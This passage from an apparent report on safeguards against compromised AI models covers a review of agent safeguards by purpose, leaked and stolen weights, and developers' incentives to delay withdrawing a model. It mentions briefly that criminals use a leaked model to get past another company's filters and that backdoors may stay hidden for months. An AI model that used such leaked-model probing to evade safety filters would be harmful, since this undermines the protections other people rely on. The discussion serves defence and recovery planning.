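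Research on attacks against agents has paid little attention to this stage. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources published up to July 2026 and counted 452 safeguards.

| Purpose | Examples | Safeguards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Approved lists of tools, checks on inputs | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detection | Scanners, monitoring of tool use | 141 | 31.2% |
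| Containment | Isolation, limited access, human approval | 48 | 10.6% |
| Correction | Cleaning memory, replacing the agent | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Revoking access, notifying those affected | 2 | 0.4% |

Switching to a fallback would count as correction under these definitions, so counting only the two recovery safeguards understates the relevant work. Together, correction and recovery make up only 3.5% of the total. The exact counts are uncertain because two reviewers who classified safeguards separately agreed on the type only 69% of the time, but the imbalance is too large for a few misclassified safeguards to explain. The review also covers only published work, and companies may have private recovery procedures.

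Researchers also don't know how well most safeguards work. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairs in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. In 382 of these, nobody had tested the safeguard against that attack. They rated the protection strong in 32 of the 278 tested pairs, partial in 107 and limited in 139. A recovery plan for agents therefore uses mostly methods borrowed from ordinary software, which developers should test on their own agents before relying on them.

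A fallback cannot replace copies of the weights outside the developer's control. A developer that released the model openly can publish the hashes of the affected files, ask hosting sites to remove those files and offer a repaired version. These measures depend on users paying attention, and a company that built a product on the model two years ago may no longer have anyone who reads the warnings.

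Business partners sometimes hold copies too. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to record every organization that hosts a model, and to write contracts that require partners with access to the weights to carry out a withdrawal. The developer then knows which organizations to contact and can at least demand that they take their copies out of service.

Someone who has stolen a model's weights is not bound by any contract, and can run the model without monitoring and take their time searching for weaknesses. Some attackers don't need to break in, because they can collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them. The developer can limit the harm by assuming that the thief knows everything the weights reveal. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, criminals use a leaked model to get past another company's filters, and that company obtains its own copy of the leaked model to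 strengthen its defences. The same approach would help if the fallback were stolen, because the developer could search its own copy for the attacks the thieves were likely to find.

### Reasons to delay or take more risk

A developer with a working fallback may still hesitate to use it. It may lose customers to a rival, and O'Brien and colleagues also mention lost sales during the outage, damage to its reputation, and lawsuits if its contracts don't allow it to withdraw the model. They contrast this with two early withdrawals. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either.

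A company loses more by being cautious when its competitors keep releasing models. Amar Ujala counts 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November 2026, three of them from OpenAI. If OpenAI had to spend four months retraining a compromised model, as the company in the coding case does, the other three would release about 26 models in that time at the same pace, and some of OpenAI's customers would switch permanently.

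The developer also bears only part of the harm from a compromised model. In the earlier example, switching was worthwhile once the probability of a compromise passed 3%, but that counted the total loss $L$. If the developer pays only a share $s$ of it, its private threshold is

$$p > q + \frac{C}{sL}$$

where $q$ is the fallback's own risk and $C$ the cost of switching. With the same figures, a developer that bears a fifth of the loss would wait until 11%. If it also expects to lose $6 million in future business, the threshold rises to 26%. Nobody has to be reckless for this to happen, only to count the costs that appear in the company's accounts.

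Some remedies make switching easier. Developers can reserve the right in their contracts to withdraw a model, and can agree on refunds in advance so that staff don't have to negotiate during an emergency. A contract can also require customers to maintain their own backups, though O'Brien and colleagues warn that some customers will ignore the requirement or build backups that don't work. Liability or fines can make the developer bear more of the harm. Regulators could also order withdrawals under the same conditions for every company, which would reduce the disadvantage of acting first.

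A good fallback can also lead a company to release a model that it would otherwise have held back, because the company believes it can withdraw the model quickly. Suppose a fallback halves the damage from a bad release, from $200 million to $100 million. If the company then accepts a 2% chance of a bad release instead of 1%, its expected loss is still $2 million.

It is unclear how often companies make this trade. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues found reports of some companies delaying products for safety tests and others rushing them out. The researchers worried that competition would lead developers to play down risks before release and rely too heavily on corrections afterwards. A fallback for sensitive subjects allowed Anthropic to release Claude Fable 5 earlier. Depending on how well the fallback works, that could be a sensible use of a safeguard or a step towards what the researchers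 feared.

A fallback should count for more in a release decision when the danger can be seen and stopped, such as a burst of wrong answers, and for very little when the danger is a backdoor that may stay hidden for months. To avoid relying too heavily on fallbacks, a company could ask its reviewers to judge each release as if no fallback existed, and to record separately how much they are relying on one.
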